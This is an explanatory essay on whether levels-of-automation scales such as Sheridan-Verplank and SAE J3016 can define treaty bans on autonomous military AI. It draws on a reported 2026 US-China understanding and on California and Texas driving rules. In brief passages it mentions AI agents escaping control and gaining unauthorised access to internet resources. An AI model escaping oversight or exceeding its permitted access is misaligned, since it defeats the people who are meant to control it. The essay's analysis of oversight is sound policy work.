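# Using levels-of-automation scales to define prohibited AI autonomy

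## What a ban on AI autonomy has to define

A levels-of-automation scale ranks the ways a person and a machine can divide work or authority. The levels range from the person doing everything to the machine acting without asking anyone. Two of the best-known scales are the ten levels of the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank and the driving levels of SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. Engineers built these scales to design and describe equipment, but a treaty or public pledge could use one to forbid AI systems to operate above a chosen level. Whether that would work depends first on what such a ban has to define, and a recent understanding between the United States and China shows how much a short sentence can leave undefined.

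### The Shenzhen understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a limit to military AI. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also stated the limit more briefly in the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

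VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The military part therefore rests on the spoken account of one official, Bessent. He is well placed to give it because he leads for the United States on relations with China and had already met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up a dialogue on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump was vaguer. He announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted, gave no details of their content, timing or application. When NBC asked him what safeguards on a "minimum basis" meant, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

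The Chinese account is more general. Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Xinhua state news agency report carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs pointed out in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. None of this suggests that Beijing rejects Bessent's version. But a Chinese official could say the agreement was for "human control" and an American official could say it was for "involved", and no document would settle who was right.

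Bessent's own sentences have trouble enough. Their scope shifts from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" to the launch of a "major military operation". The first would take in software that routes fuel trucks. The last might cover only the order that opens a campaign and leave out every strike that follows. Four of his expressions can each bear a reading that forbids very little and another that forbids a great deal:

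| Expression | A reading that forbids little | A reading that forbids much |
|---|---|---|
| "SI" | Only systems more capable than people | Any military software that uses machine learning |
| "major military actions" | Opening a war | Any use of force, down to a single shot |
| "autonomous" | The machine selects a target and fires, and no person has set any limits | The machine carries out any step without asking |
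| "involved" | An officer approved the mission plan last week | An officer approves each strike |

Two governments could sincerely claim to comply with the same ban while following opposite practices. One could read it loosely and let a commander sign a mission order on Monday that allows a group of drones to choose and attack targets until Friday. The other could read it strictly and require an officer to approve each shot before a ship's defences fire at an incoming missile.

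Even the name of the technology is unsettled. After an earlier summit in Washington, in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting SI incidents, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry spokesperson said that China valued the American position and respected the American wording, which is not the same as adopting it, in answers reported by 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The term matters for a ban because "superintelligence" usually means an AI far more capable than any person, and a party could argue that an ordinary target-recognition program falls outside it.

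Translation can also change what a ban prohibits, as when two Chinese-language outlets turned the same remark by Bessent into different rules. 聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, a Taiwanese report, says that SI may not 自主運作 ("operate autonomously") in major military actions, while 張's *APEC｜貝森特：中美元首達共識 凡涉AI技術軍事決策須有人類參與*, a Hong Kong report, says that it may not 自主決策 ("decide autonomously"). The Taiwanese wording covers a missile that steers itself for an hour towards a building that an officer chose, but the Hong Kong wording may not, because the missile arguably decides nothing of importance. The Hong Kong wording covers software that draws up a list of targets for human pilots to bomb, which the Taiwanese wording may miss because people carry out the strikes. These are press translations with no official standing, but official translators would face the same choice.

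### The narrower statement of 2024

An earlier agreement between the same two countries avoided some of this. Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Xi meets Biden in Lima*, 2024). According to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, the White House said afterwards that both leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese government repeated the point in its summary. The leaders also stressed the need for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland that May, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions.

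The 2024 statement has two advantages over the 2026 understanding. Both governments put it in writing, and it names a single decision. It clearly covers an order to use a nuclear weapon, with no need to define "major", and in the United States only the president can give that order. If early-warning software reports an attack and leaves a president ten minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, but based on information that a machine assembled. The statement does not settle whether that counts as human control.

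The 2026 understanding keeps the older statement's vague requirement that a human have some role, but no longer specifies which decision that role applies to. Covering more uses may have required this loss of precision. A clause limited to nuclear use does not cover conventional strikes or cyberattacks, where militaries have far more opportunities to hand decisions to software.

### Four questions for any clause

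Put together, the gaps in the two texts give four questions that a drafter has to answer:

1. Which decisions does the clause cover? The 2024 statement answers this one. The 2026 understanding answers it with the word "major".
2. How much may the machine do alone? Finding a target, recommending an attack and carrying it out are separate functions, and a clause can treat each differently.
3. What act must a person perform? Approving, supervising and writing the rules in advance are all forms of involvement.
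4. What would show a breach? Somebody has to be able to tell a forbidden act from a permitted one after the event.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the 2026 understanding, and both still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed. (The headline itself shows the problem with the third question: "involved" has become "in charge".)

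The fourth question is probably the hardest, because a drone strike that an officer approved looks the same from the outside as one that no officer approved. The incident channel agreed in September serves another purpose, and even there the parties still have to settle definitions. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He said a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The victim of such an intrusion would have traces of it and a reason to complain, but any traces of a missing approval inside a military command would be held by the party that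 broke the rule.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

The second and third questions need a few terms. *Automation* means that a machine does all or part of a job that a person would otherwise do. A washing machine, for example, fills, turns and drains in an order its designers fixed. *Autonomy* usually means that the machine also chooses how to act, without asking, in circumstances nobody scripted. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a chair left in the middle of the room has a little autonomy. The border between the two is blurred, and writers draw it in different places, which is one reason a ban on "autonomous" systems invites dispute if it doesn't define the term.

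The *loop* is the cycle in which a system takes in information, settles on an action and carries it out. People who discuss human control commonly describe three positions for the person:

- A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until a person says yes. A banking app that holds a payment until the customer confirms it works this way. The requirement for that yes is *prior approval*.
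- A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, like a driver who lets cruise control hold the speed and keeps a foot near the brake. Some systems allow only a limited time for stopping an action that otherwise goes ahead, and that limited time is a *veto window*.
- A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene before the machine acts. A car's airbag inflates faster than any passenger could approve or refuse.

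Less human involvement does not always mean more danger. Designers made the airbag deploy without human input because a person would be too slow, and its one function is narrow and well tested.

These terms are more precise than "involved", since a clause that requires a human in the loop rules out mere supervision. But they describe the person's place in the process, not how well the person judges. An officer who approves three hundred recommendations in an hour is in the loop for every one of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A military that adopts AI for speed also has a lasting incentive to keep human review short, and Liao noted that China's military wants AI in order to decide faster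 than its adversaries.

### Why limit uses when the models are already out

It is no longer practical for a government worried about autonomous weapons to keep many capable AI models out of military hands, because anyone can download, inspect and modify the parameters of open-weight models. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes how Chinese developers have increasingly promoted these models. Experts warn that users can alter and redistribute them with little oversight, according to NDTV's *Explained*. As an example of their benefits, the same report describes how the model repository Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

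A ban on possessing such a model would require recalling copies from owners whom nobody has listed. A ban on a use would require less, because it binds a government's own armed forces, which already work under orders and rules of engagement. It also leaves the model available for defence, logistics and civilian work. In China's account of the September summit, which also emphasised use, Xi spoke of jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

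Limits on use also suit two rivals who do not want to slow down. Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Washington is thus pursuing a shared limit on what militaries do with AI and a unilateral limit on how much computing power China can obtain.

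The weakness of a use limit is that it leaves the forbidden capability in place. If a drone can select its own targets and only a software setting makes it wait for approval, a commander can change the setting in a moment, perhaps in the middle of a war. Satellites can photograph a chip factory during the years it takes to build, but a changed setting gives no such warning, so the fourth question is harder for drafters who choose to restrict uses.

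### What draws drafters to a scale

People can interpret words like "autonomous" and "involved" differently, so a drafter has good reason to use a published scale. Such a scale describes each level, which lets engineers, officers and lawyers argue about the same text instead of their own ideas of autonomy. It also ranks the levels, so a limit of "no higher than level 5 on the named scale" prohibits levels 6 to 10 without listing them. The parties can then bargain over a single number. If one proposes 4 and the other 6, both know which is stricter.

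Numbers are also easier to translate than adjectives. A translator turning "autonomous" into Chinese has to choose between "operate" and "decide", but can leave the figure 5 as it is. The description of level 5 still needs translating, and the dispute over those two meanings can recur there. However, the parties then have only one fixed document to translate, once, and can agree on its difficult words before they sign.

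An ordered scale can support a range of responses instead of a single prohibition. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute in Beijing, has argued for shared risk terms and graded responses in place of one fixed red line. A single line requires the parties to agree at the outset exactly what is intolerable, and conduct just short of it has no consequence. Under a graded scheme, a lesser event could lead to a notification, a worse one to urgent talks, and only the worst to a halt. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggested part of such a scheme for AI incidents, telling VOA that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

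Every step in a graded scheme needs its own boundary, so four grades give a government that wants to delay three boundaries to dispute. A graded scheme may also forbid nothing outright, and most people would want an outright ban for a decision such as nuclear use. The two approaches can be combined, with a fixed line for a few named decisions and graded duties for the rest. Both a purely graded scheme and a combined one must specify what the grades measure. Liu is concerned with risk, whereas a levels-of-automation scale measures how work is divided, and the airbag example shows that the two do not always match.

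A scale is mainly useful for answering the second of the four questions. It may partly answer the third if its levels specify approval or veto. It cannot identify which decisions a clause should cover, and it provides no evidence of a breach. It is also no help with any of the questions until the clause names it, because level 3 describes different arrangements on the Sheridan–Verplank and SAE scales.

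## The Sheridan–Verplank scale and the SAE driving levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out their ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 MIT report. They reviewed how people control such machines in underwater search, object recovery and manipulation, and how the operator's part changes with the degree of automation. An operator on a ship who works a robot arm on the seabed has a poor view and a slow link. With an acoustic link to a vehicle three kilometres down, four seconds pass between a command and the first sign of its effect, because sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater. A computer on the vehicle can help by doing part of the work.

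Nobody at the time had a fully autonomous undersea robot or knew how to build one. The practical course was to add modest computer help to remotely operated machines and leave planning and decisions to people. The ten levels describe the ways the operator and the computer can share a decision.

### Ten levels in two wordings

Sheridan restated the levels in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. Later writers often attribute the 2000 wording to Sheridan and Verplank, although it differs from the original at several levels. The table paraphrases both versions.

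| Level | 1978 wording | 2000 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
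| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The same |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a restricted time to veto the action before it goes ahead |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The same |
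| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The same |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides to | The same |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

Some differences in wording could decide a case under a treaty. At level 6, a missile battery that gives its crew eight seconds to cancel a launch meets the 2000 wording, which requires only "a restricted time". It may not meet the original wording, which requires "plenty of time", because the crew could reasonably argue that eight seconds is not plenty.

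The two wordings also differ at levels 10 and 1. The drones whose mission order runs from Monday to Friday stay below level 10 on the 1978 wording, because a person decided that the job should be done. On the 2000 wording, they reach level 10 if they ignore all further human input. A torpedo that runs to a point its crew typed in fits level 1 on the 1978 wording, where the machine carries out what a person has decided, but not on the 2000 wording, where the person also takes every action. A clause that relies on this scale therefore has to name the wording as well as the level number.

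### Three measures in one column

The levels form a single column, but they do not all differ in the same way. Levels 1 to 4 differ mainly in how many options the computer presents to the person. Levels 4 to 7 differ in who authorises the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person is told afterwards.

Steps that look equal on the scale therefore differ greatly as legal limits. A move from level 2 to level 4 leaves every action to a person, although a single suggestion may steer that person more than a full list would. After a move from 8 to 9, the operator can no longer get an answer by asking, but the machine gains no new power to act. A move from 5 to 6 lets the machine act without anyone's consent.

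Real systems can also combine properties from different levels. For example, a program might show an officer three options, start a countdown, and carry out the option it ranks highest if the officer has not chosen by the end. In the 2000 wording, the short list belongs at level 3 and the countdown at level 6. Another program might ask for approval before every action but never report the results. It would qualify as level 5, which does not require reporting. Because level 7 systems must always report, a government that capped autonomy at level 5 could know less about what its machines had done than one that allowed level 7.

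For a ban, the steps that matter most are 5, 6 and 7. Imagine a program that guards a power station's network, detects an intruder and selects a response, which is to cut the station off from the internet:

- At level 5 (prior approval), the program asks the engineer on duty and waits, all night if necessary.
- At level 6 (a veto window), it announces that it will cut the connection in sixty seconds unless the engineer stops it.
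- At level 7 (act then inform), it cuts the connection and sends the engineer a message.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in practice when nobody answers. If the engineer is asleep, the level 5 program does nothing and the level 6 program goes ahead. An enemy who jammed the link between a weapon and its operator would stop a weapon that needs prior approval, but a weapon with a veto window would act alone. The scale also sets no length for the window, so level 6 includes both a system that waits two seconds and one that waits two days.

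A person can still have some influence at level 7 when a system makes many decisions in a row. An operator who learns of each shot immediately after it is fired can prevent the next one. Whether that counts as supervision depends on what the clause treats as one decision. The system is at level 7 if the decision is a single shot, but at level 5 if it is a ten-minute engagement that an officer approved at the start.

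### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't show which part of a job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by dividing a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. For example, a driver using a satellite navigation app leaves the first two stages almost entirely to the phone, accepts or rejects the one route it suggests, and does all the driving.

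The ten levels describe decisions, so they fit the choosing stage best. For the other stages a rough "low" or "high" is usually enough. Here is how the profile of a ship's air-defence system might look if the crew can switch it between two modes:

| Stage | What the system does | Approval mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar sweeps the sky and starts a track on each object it detects | High | High |
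| Analysing it | The computer works out each object's speed, course and likely identity, and ranks the threats | High | High |
| Choosing | The computer picks a target and a weapon | Level 5: an officer must approve | Level 7: the computer goes ahead and reports |
| Acting | The launcher aims and fires, and the missile steers itself | High | High |

The switch changes one of the four entries in the profile. A single grade of 5 makes the system in approval mode sound half manual. The profile shows that the officer only approves the shot, and that most of what the officer knows about the target comes from two stages that the machine performs alone. If the computer mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the officer may approve the shot in good faith, and the shot would still comply with the clause. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons leaves the same gap for warning software.

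With a profile, a drafter can set a different limit for each stage. A clause could limit the choosing stage to level 5 and require a person to confirm the target's identity from a source other than the computer's own classification, while leaving radar search and missile steering unrestricted. This takes more negotiation, because the parties must agree on up to four limits instead of one. They may also disagree about where one stage ends and the next begins. Ranking threats is analysis, but when an officer has ten seconds to decide and always shoots at the top threat on the list, ranking the threats is almost the same as choosing the target.

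Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A designer proposes a level for each stage and then considers its effects on the people involved: their mental workload, their grasp of the situation, their readiness to trust the machine without checking it, and the loss of skills they no longer practise. The designer also weighs how reliable the automation is, how easily it fits with other systems, and what the consequences of a decision or action might be. In this method the harm that a wrong action could do is a separate consideration that helps to determine the right level. (Researchers dispute how useful any such scale is.)

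### What the driving levels grade

The driving levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE International first issued it in 2014 and prepared the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text. The six levels, from 0 to 5, apply only to motor vehicles on roads. They depend on how a person and a system share one defined task, driving, as well as who handles failures and the conditions in which the system works.

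The SAE levels cover only the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. Even a level 5 car goes where somebody sends it, and its level stays the same if a delivery company has software pick the destinations. A military scale built on this pattern would grade how a drone flies and avoids obstacles but leave out the decision to send it, which may be what a treaty most needs to cover.

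SAE International counts a system as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task on a *sustained* basis, meaning both during and between events on the road. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, so a car with no other automation is at SAE level 0. On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the decision to brake would rank at level 7 or higher out of 10, because the system acts without the driver's approval. The ratings differ because the SAE levels classify a system's continuing role, while the Sheridan–Verplank scale classifies a single decision.

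SAE levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the person must watch the surroundings. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and correct the system's mistakes. At level 3 the person may stop watching but must be *receptive*, or able to notice an alert and act on it. SAE International illustrates the difference between monitoring and receptivity with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it.

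*Fallback* is the response when a part fails or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions it can handle. At SAE level 3, a person performs the fallback. The system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. At levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to perform the fallback itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder, stopping and switching on the hazard lights.

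Those conditions are the *operational design domain*. They can include road type, weather, time of day and speed. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
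| 1: driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At SAE level 5, "unlimited" means that the car can drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person reasonably could, so it may still have to pull over in a white-out snowstorm.

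### Assigning an SAE level

SAE International bases the level on five elements, which work as a series of questions:

1. Does the system perform either the steering or the speed control on a sustained basis? If not, it is at level 0.
2. Does it perform both at once? If not, it is at level 1.
3. Does it also watch the surroundings and respond to them? If not, it is at level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, it is at level 3.
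5. Does it work only within a limited operational design domain? If so, it is at level 4, and otherwise at level 5.

For example, a feature that steers and controls speed together in heavy motorway traffic passes the first two questions. It passes the third if it detects and responds to the cars around it without the driver's help. If it then reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and signals the person behind the wheel to take over, it fails the fourth question and is at SAE level 3.

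Suppose an engineer improves the feature so that it can park on the hard shoulder whenever the shoulder is clear. It remains at level 3 because it still needs the person where there is no free shoulder. SAE International reserves level 4 for features that can always reach a safe stop by themselves when they need to, and it allows no fractional levels such as 3.5. Two features can therefore share a level even if one needs human help once a year and the other needs it every ten minutes.

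The level also determines how quickly a person can take back the driving. A level 3 feature must disengage as soon as the user asks. A level 4 or 5 system may delay disengaging, for instance in a tight curve or in a convoy spaced too closely for a human to drive in safely. A treaty that requires a human to be able to intervene at any moment would conflict with this delay, even when it prevents a crash.

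The 2021 edition has no published successor, but one is in preparation. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's online store listed SAE International's 2021 edition as the most recent. In September 2026, the British standards body's catalogue listed the ISO/SAE version as current but under review, and the German standards body dates the start of work on a new ISO/SAE edition to August 2023. Revisions can change what fits a level. Editions before 2021 limited vehicles built to run without a driver on board to levels 4 and 5, but the current one allows them at level 3 if a person elsewhere is ready to take over. A clause that cites the SAE levels should give the edition, because otherwise the engineering committee could alter a treaty obligation by revising its definitions.

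### What SAE International claims for its levels

J3016 assigns levels to driving features, not to vehicles. A single car can have level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 valet parking. Its driver can also turn all of them off and drive at level 0. The level at any moment is that of the feature in use. A rule such as "No vehicles above SAE level 3" is therefore ambiguous. It could forbid owning a car with the valet parking feature, or only forbid switching that feature on. A drone with several modes would raise the same question.

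The level also depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured" and says that no practical set of tests can conclusively identify or verify the level of an automated driving feature. A prototype that its maker intends as level 4 is at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and is ready to take the wheel. Someone who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving still counts, under the scale, as the user who is ready to take over.

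A manufacturer still can't assign any level it likes. If a feature described as level 4 sometimes depends on a remote person to perform the fallback, an outsider can point out that it fails the definition and belongs at level 3. But that check corrects a level that is too high, while enforcing a ban requires catching a party that claims a level lower than the true one. The SAE method is of little use for this, because the roles depend on both the design and the instructions to the user, and the elements listed for each level are only a minimum. A manufacturer could build a feature with more ability than level 2 requires, instruct the driver to supervise it at all times, and defend the level 2 label. A government could defend a low level for a weapon in the same way, by putting an instruction to supervise it in the operating manual.

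SAE International's third statement is that the levels are "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". The document imposes no requirements, and SAE International warns against concluding from a feature's level that it is unsafe or non-compliant. Some transport laws still refer to the levels, which SAE International partly expected, since it lists "answering questions of scope" for laws and regulations among the document's purposes. A legislator can therefore use a level to define which vehicles a rule covers, but must justify the rule on other grounds.

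The words "no higher than" also need care with this scale. According to SAE International, the levels are nominal, not ordinal, so the numbers are names and don't rank systems by merit or technical sophistication. The five questions do add duties in a fixed order, so a drafter can fairly say that a level 4 system takes on more of the driving than a level 3 system, but it is not necessarily more advanced or more dangerous. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades on tracks with barriers that keep everything else out. A level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is a harder engineering problem and probably exposes more people to harm if it goes wrong. SAE International acknowledges that the system's role and its operating conditions are separate matters, which the levels combine for simplicity. A proper description of a feature therefore includes both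 its level and its operational design domain. A ban that gave only the level would treat the airport shuttle more strictly than the car on the open road.

SAE International also avoids two words that the American and Chinese statements rely on. It does not call driving automation "autonomous", because some people use the word only for level 5 and others use it for every level, and because even the most advanced systems follow their users' commands rather than govern themselves. It strongly discourages using "control" without qualification, which has different meanings in engineering, law and everyday speech. Instead, it specifies who performs each part of the task. By that standard, Bessent's "autonomous" and Xi's "human control" would both have to be replaced with a list of functions and the person responsible for each.

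### What the scales were for

Sheridan and Verplank wanted to describe how an operator and a computer could share the work of an undersea vehicle, when the computer could do little of it. The four-stage model was meant to help designers choose what to automate. Both were written for readers who could pick any level and wanted the one that worked best.

SAE International had a different problem: engineers, companies and officials were using the same words for different machines. Its levels began as an effort to establish common terminology, as *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) recounts. SAE took most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, whose own report examined the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added level 5. Despite this legal background, SAE's levels were a vocabulary. Nobody designed either scale to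 forbid anything, and neither marks a level above which a machine becomes unacceptable.

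## What happened when transport rules adopted levels

SAE International calls its levels technical rather than legal, but lawmakers needed a way to specify which cars their rules covered, and states such as California and Texas wrote the levels into law. Britain considered the same levels and chose other wording. Regulators of ships and aircraft drew up their own scales. Companies have had years to work out the limits of some of these rules, so transport offers good evidence of how levels work in practice when companies have money at stake.

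### California and Tesla's level 2 label

California forbids operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads without a permit. Until 2026, its rules for vehicles in public use defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring and that meets SAE level 3, 4 or 5, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. A car with only a level 2 feature fell outside this definition, regardless of how well it drove.

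The 2026 version of the rules, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Order to Adopt*, requires a manufacturer to test an ordinary level 3 car for 50,000 miles on public roads before the public can use it. The manufacturer must also describe its *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and hand over data on collisions, braking events and system failures. These rules require none of this at level 2.

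Tesla sold a "Full Self-Driving" package for $10,000 while telling the DMV that it was a level 2 feature. In November 2020, it wrote that the test version could not recognise or respond to things such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. In December, it added that the finished product would still be level 2, as Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported. In the December letter, which The Deep Dive quoted at more length, Tesla said it expected no changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system". DDT, or dynamic driving task, is SAE International's own term, and Tesla was using it to stay below the threshold.

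Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was meanwhile predicting level 5 by the end of 2021. The DMV asked Tesla about this on a call that March and later released its memo of the call (California DMV, 2021). CJ Moore, a director of Tesla's driver-assistance software, said that Musk's tweet did not match engineering reality and that Tesla was at level 2. The trial then had 824 cars in 37 states, 71 of them with drivers who did not work for Tesla. According to the memo, moving to a higher level would take something like one or two million miles per driver intervention. In a follow-up letter, the DMV recorded that Tesla would seek permits if it developed features at level 3 or above.

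The figure of one or two million miles measures reliability, but an SAE level depends on the role the manufacturer designs for the system. Tesla's promise therefore had no fixed trigger. The company would decide when it had reached level 3, and it would not have to ask for permission until then.

The level 2 label may still have been accurate, because a system that cannot respond to a fire engine needs a driver who is watching, which is what level 2 means. But Tesla's website also said that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which describes a design well above level 2.

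The DMV used the sentence to challenge Tesla's advertising, not its level 2 classification. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the California DMV had adopted a judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. According to CBT News, the judge reasoned that the name "Autopilot" misrepresents technology that does not reach SAE levels 3, 4 or 5. The state's case relied on the level 2 label being correct. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) explains that Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its package and avoided a suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing.

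The label also left a gap in the state's records. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth straight year, according to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, logged more than 13 million and obtained seven approvals before it could charge passengers for driverless rides. Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area used human drivers with the "Full Self-Driving" software switched on, so those trips did not count as autonomous driving.

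The threshold still had some effect. In February 2026, Tesla held only the permit for testing with a safety driver, so it could not lawfully remove the driver from its Californian taxis. The label also didn't protect Tesla from laws that don't use levels. In 2024, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened a defect inquiry into every version of "Full Self-Driving", which the agency described as a "partial automation system".

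### The position in 2026

California's new rules, which the DMV adopted in April 2026, make it harder for a manufacturer to choose its own level. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft, extends the definition to vehicles "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at SAE levels 3 to 5. A company can no longer avoid the definition just because its system does not yet work well enough. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV may also classify a vehicle using any relevant information, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources. Under that test, the sentence on Tesla's website would be evidence about the vehicle's level as well as about Tesla's advertising.

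The California DMV (2025) also proposed tying its definition to one SAE edition. The old wording cited the 2021 text "as may be revised", and the proposal deletes those words.

Above the threshold, the level still affects a manufacturer's duties. An applicant with a level 3 feature must report failures that stop the system from driving reliably, while an applicant at level 4 or 5 must report cases where a vehicle became immobilised. This use of levels is sensible because a person should take over when a level 3 system fails, but an empty level 4 taxi may block the road. A company must apply to modify its driverless testing permit if it wants to change the level of a vehicle on it, according to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025).

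The rules may not last in this form. In August 2026, the Teamsters union sued to have them repealed, days before the DMV issued the first permits for testing autonomous trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

Texas set its threshold one level higher. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* counts level 3 as an automated driving system, but the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* requires authorisation only for commercial vehicles capable of level 4 or 5. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026. A level 3 car in commercial use can therefore need a permit in California without needing this authorisation in Texas, even though both states cite the same SAE document.

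Texas also relies heavily on what companies tell it. Applicants self-certify that their vehicles meet the requirements, according to Shelby County Today's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles*. The Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) describes a complaint process for serious safety concerns, which the state opened when enforcement began. The state may therefore learn of an operator's mistake about its own vehicle only after something has gone wrong.

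Sometimes a vehicle's hardware limits which level a company can plausibly declare. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in some American cities by November 2026. Nobody in the front seat could correct its steering, so Tesla could hardly call it level 2 unless someone supervised and drove it remotely. Most software has no comparable feature that an inspector could check against the declared level.

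### Britain's self-driving test

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published their joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022. They found the SAE levels useful for discussion but did not want them to have legal consequences. The levels don't determine whether a person can safely stop watching the road, or who should be held responsible for a crash.

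Level 3 caused particular difficulty. SAE International expects the person to respond both to a request to intervene and to an obvious but unannounced failure, such as a broken suspension part that pulls the car to one side. California's rules include both duties. The Commissions thought it unfair to tell people that they need not watch and then blame them for missing something. They recommended that a self-driving car should require its user to act only after a clear and timely demand to take over. Only some level 3 features would meet that condition, so the level number could not serve as the legal test.

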